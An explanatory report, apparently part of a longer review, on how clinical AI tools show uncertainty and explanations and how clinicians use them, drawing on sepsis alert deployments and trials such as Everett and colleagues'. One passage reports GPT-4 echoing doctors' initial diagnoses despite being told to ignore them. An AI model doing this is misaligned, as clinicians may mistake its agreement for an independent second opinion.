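Token probabilities also depend on the choice of words, so they can differ from certainty about the diagnosis. Suppose a model would begin its answer with "heart attack" 45% of the time, "myocardial infarction" 40% and "pulmonary embolism" 15%. The first two mean the same thing, so the model would give that diagnosis 85% of the time, but the most likely wording has a probability of only 45%. A token probability can also be too high after a long explanation. Once the model has written several sentences in favour of a heart attack, the words "heart attack" become very likely to come next, even if the argument is wrong.

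The third approach is to ask the same question several times and compare the meaning of the answers. If eight of ten answers mean heart attack and two mean pulmonary embolism, the agreement is 80%. This avoids the problem of different wordings, but it takes ten times the computation, and a person or a program has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

Answers can agree and still be wrong, as when the cough model repeated its mistakes. If a doctor forgets to mention that her patient has just had a long flight, all ten answers may leave out pulmonary embolism. Hunton and colleagues note that the same question can produce different answers and that the clinician's framing also affects the result, but a doctor who asks only once won't see either effect.

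Whichever approach a developer uses, the certainty figure needs the same calibration test as any other. It also has to come from the model that makes the diagnosis. In Xu and colleagues' set-up, a figure from GPT-4V would have described its confidence in its own text, but the physician needed to know how likely the image model's diagnosis was to be right.

### Marking doubt within an answer

A single confidence figure for a long answer can hide which parts are uncertain. A model's diagnosis of an infection might be almost certain while its choice of antibiotic is doubtful. A doctor cannot tell from a figure of 70% for the whole answer which part to check.

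Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed markings help. Their 192 participants answered eight factual medical questions chosen to be too difficult for most lay people. They were given answers from gpt-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, and could search the web and open links to check them. Because the task was to find information, the study does not show how clinicians would decide about a patient.

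One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw the same answers with one of three markings:

- a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure
- red shading on individual words, darker where the token probabilities were lower.

Shading the words made participants agree with the AI more often, although the researchers had hoped to encourage appropriate scepticism. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so more agreement was not in itself a benefit. The bar and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they made participants less confident in their own answers. None of the markings reliably improved accuracy, perhaps partly because the questions were hard.

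The diagram also made participants less likely to search the web or open the links. It showed them which step of the argument was doubtful, which should have made checking easier, but they seem to have relied on the model's own figures instead. This is a serious drawback when the model is often overconfident.

The three markings used different graphics as well as different levels of detail. The bar and the diagram used figures that the model stated, while the shading used token probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues chose these differences deliberately, because developers use different methods at each level, but the shading's effect could therefore come from the colours or the probabilities as much as from the finer detail.

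The wording of doubt can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

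## What changes when the displays are used in daily work?

Participants in a vignette study can hardly avoid seeing the AI's result. On a ward, an alert arrives while the nurse is doing something else, and she can close it without reading the factors behind it. A display that works in an experiment may therefore have little effect in daily use. If a factor list would improve 5 decisions in every 100 when clinicians always read it, it would improve only 1 in every 100 when they read it one time in five.

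### What one sepsis tool shows

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at a 285-bed US hospital. TREWS predicts sepsis from a patient's records. After an alert, a clinician opens the TREWS page and confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until there is more information. The page lists the measurements the model used, with the patient's values, and stars the most important measurements.

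To choose which values to star, the software replaces each value in turn with the population average and checks how much the predicted risk changes. In the earlier example, a method like this would give lactate 24 points and breathing rate 20, a total of 44, although the risk rose by only 30. TREWS shows clinicians only the stars, without scores or a ranking, so they don't see totals that don't add up.

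Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 53% within an hour. According to Henry and colleagues, with most such systems, either users respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them.

Henry and colleagues do not report how often clinicians looked at the stars, and an evaluation does not show that the clinician did. They interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months, and found that lack of time limited the use of features such as the importance markings. None of the interviewees fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked whether readings had crossed fixed thresholds. The interviewees did not think understanding the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions. Their trust came from using the system, from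 colleagues' recommendations and from evidence that it had worked in other patients.

This differs from what the Toronto clinicians asked for before their hospital had such tools. One reason may be that TREWS users could check the alert against the patient. At clinicians' request, the version at this hospital alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, which gave users something to check at the bedside but delayed the warning.

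Usage counts from other deployed tools can be easy to misread. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* reports that a hospital system's software showed the model's scores in 1,122 patient lists and 3,374 single-patient reports over three weeks in 2020. These figures don't measure how often anyone studied the reasons for a score.

Clinicians can also understand a factor list without expecting to use it. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, nurses and physicians correctly answered questions about a prototype's list of influential factors. But the nurses suspected nobody would use it in daily practice, and the physicians wondered how clinicians would act on it.

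### Can the display take credit for better outcomes?

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that a prospective study at several hospitals linked TREWS to fewer deaths from sepsis, shorter organ failure and faster antibiotic treatment. It contrasts this with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool from an electronic health records supplier. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of that model's alerts in 2023.

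The Epic model reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, but only 53% of the time when it used only data from before a blood culture was ordered. Doctors usually order a blood culture because they already suspect a serious infection, which means much of the model's apparent performance came from their suspicions. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they often bypassed Epic's alert because the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis or the alert conflicted with their own assessment.

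Some developers deliberately use clinicians' suspicions to make predictions. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes CONCERN, a tool that predicts deterioration partly from how nurses' documentation changes when they are worried about a patient. The score might alert a doctor who has not seen the patient, but it may add little to what the worried nurse already knows.

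The display may have contributed to the poor response to Epic's alerts. Clinicians complained that they could not review the patient's record without leaving the alert window. But the two sepsis tools also differ in their training data, what they predict and the support hospitals gave them, so comparing them cannot show how much the display mattered.

A before-and-after study of COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, has a similar problem. COMPOSER labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction, a form of selective prediction that Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments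 before and after COMPOSER began sending alerts to nurses. The departments got the model and its alerts together, so comparing the two periods cannot show what the "indeterminate" label contributed.

To isolate the display's effect, a hospital would have to run the same model everywhere and randomly assign wards or clinicians to different versions of the screen. None of the deployment studies described here did this, so they cannot show whether a factor list or a certainty figure improved patients' outcomes.

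Daily work may also produce different mistakes from those in experiments. Many vignette studies warn about clinicians accepting wrong advice, but a tool also cannot help patients if clinicians ignore it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites two real deployments, one for preventing blood clots in hospitalised children and one for emergency triage, in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their initial judgement and patients' outcomes did not change.

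False alarms are also more common on wards than in most of the experiments. Only 38% of the TREWS alerts that clinicians evaluated were for patients with confirmed sepsis. If a new display raised clinicians' acceptance of both true and false alerts by 10 percentage points, they would act on about four more cases of sepsis and six more false alarms per 100 alerts. They would make fewer correct decisions overall, but the display could still be worthwhile because missing sepsis can be fatal.

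### Who benefits from AI advice?

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled.

Clinicians' attitudes to AI before using the tool predicted how readily they accepted its advice in 10 of the 11 studies that examined this. None of the 11 tested whether those attitudes affected the quality of decisions. Wrong advice lowered performance in 9 of 10 studies.

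Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations increased the harm from wrong advice. Two others found that explanations had the desired effect of reducing clinicians' trust in the AI when its answer was wrong.

Expertise had no consistent effect either. Nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how good the clinician is compared with the AI. If an AI is right in 80% of cases, a trainee who is right in 60% would gain 20 percentage points by always following it, while a specialist who is right in 90% would lose 10. Experts accepted advice less often in five of the ten studies that measured this, which protects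 them from bad advice but also means they miss some good advice.

Only two of the 45 studies tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was. In one, the certainty figure improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because of automation bias.

### Do doctors learn when the AI is wrong?

TREWS users said they came to trust the system partly by watching how it behaved. That trust is well founded only if clinicians notice when outcomes contradict the AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two online experiments with physicians (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026).

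Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100.

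| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug (105 physicians): patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug (118 physicians): patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

Physicians can make wrong labels look right by acting on them. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, because more of the "high sensitivity" patients got the drug. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at the same 70% rate.

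The same thing could happen on a ward. If a false sepsis alert leads to antibiotics and the patient stays well, the clinicians may conclude that the alert saved her, because they cannot see what would have happened without it.

In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was had a clear effect on how often they gave the drug. Attitudes did matter in Jackson and colleagues' review, but given this result, a survey of staff attitudes might not identify who will follow a faulty tool.

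The experiments had no group that saw the patients without AI labels or with labels from a person, so they cannot show how much of the effect is specific to AI. People often overestimate how well useless treatments work when most patients recover anyway. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification system can be sensible when you know nothing about the disease. Real clinicians know much more about their patients, but learning is harder for them because outcomes arrive late and also depend on other treatments.

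A hospital can sometimes use its records to tell clinicians how often they were right to accept or override the AI. None of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review tested this kind of feedback, and only one followed users over time. In that study, clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose steadily during two weeks with the tool.

### Should the clinician answer first?

Another way to protect clinicians' judgement is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people stop and think before they accept advice.

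*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 43 wrote down their diagnoses and next steps before consulting the AI, while the other 27 saw the AI's analysis first. The software could show both groups a table of where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

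Graders who did not know where the answers came from gave doctors who answered first an average score of 82%, and those who saw the AI first 85%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Answering first therefore brought no measurable benefit and may have made these decisions worse.

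The AI scored 87% on its own, while the doctors scored 75% before they saw its advice. Because the AI was so much better, the order that makes doctors follow it more closely should produce higher scores. Everett and colleagues did not report separate results for right and wrong advice, so the trial does not show whether committing to an answer first helps doctors resist the AI's errors.

The 75% came from the first answers of the 43 doctors who later consulted the AI. After they consulted it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

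The doctors' answers also influenced the AI, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, but in only 3% when the AI had answered first. A developer could avoid this by not showing the AI the doctor's answers until it has finished its own analysis. Otherwise, a doctor may mistake the AI's agreement for an independent second opinion when it partly reflects her own answers.

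Other evidence on order is limited. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which clinicians did better when the AI's recommendation came first. In the dermatology experiment with written reasons, order made no clear difference to accuracy.

Answering first may also take longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was statistically significant. That delay may be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis but not for every alert on a busy ward.

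The pharmacists who saw a histogram decided faster on average than those who did not, so more information does not always slow people down. But time pressure can change how clinicians use a tool. In one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, a time limit made clinicians working without AI less accurate, while those with AI made up for the lost accuracy by relying on the AI more.

### Greater confidence without a clear gain in accuracy

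Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a much fuller display in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. Their system, AICare, shows how a patient's risk has changed from visit to visit, lists the most important factors with their values, and adds a summary written by a language model. Clinicians can click on a factor to see its history or compare the patient with others.

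The 16 participants worked in kidney medicine or obstetrics at Chinese hospitals and included doctors, nurses and medical students. Each assessed five past cases with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the record. The hospitals already used AICare in daily work, but the test took place in a quiet office. The ordinary summary contained no AI prediction, so the study cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the prediction.

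Participants' confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 with AICare (p = 0.018), and they found the work less demanding. The researchers measured accuracy for only eight participants, all from one hospital. Their accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% (25 to 29 correct assessments out of 40), which could easily be chance (p = 0.62). The study was too small to rule out a real improvement, but it provides no good evidence that the extra confidence was justified.

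The five senior clinicians in this group went from 14 to 20 correct assessments out of 25, while the three junior ones went from 11 to 9 out of 15. Both changes could be due to chance, but screen recordings of 12 participants suggest a possible reason for a difference between senior and junior clinicians. Senior clinicians scrolled or paged through the factor list about twice as often as junior ones and inspected individual points on the risk curve more often. Only three of the 12 were junior, so the recordings are weak evidence about junior clinicians in general. Participants averaged about two minutes per case with or without AICare.

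Some participants used the details to find fault with the system. One chief physician objected that the written summary had flagged a digestive disease although the recorded value for it was zero. The factor list shows the recorded values, so a clinician who has time to compare it with the summary can catch such a mistake.
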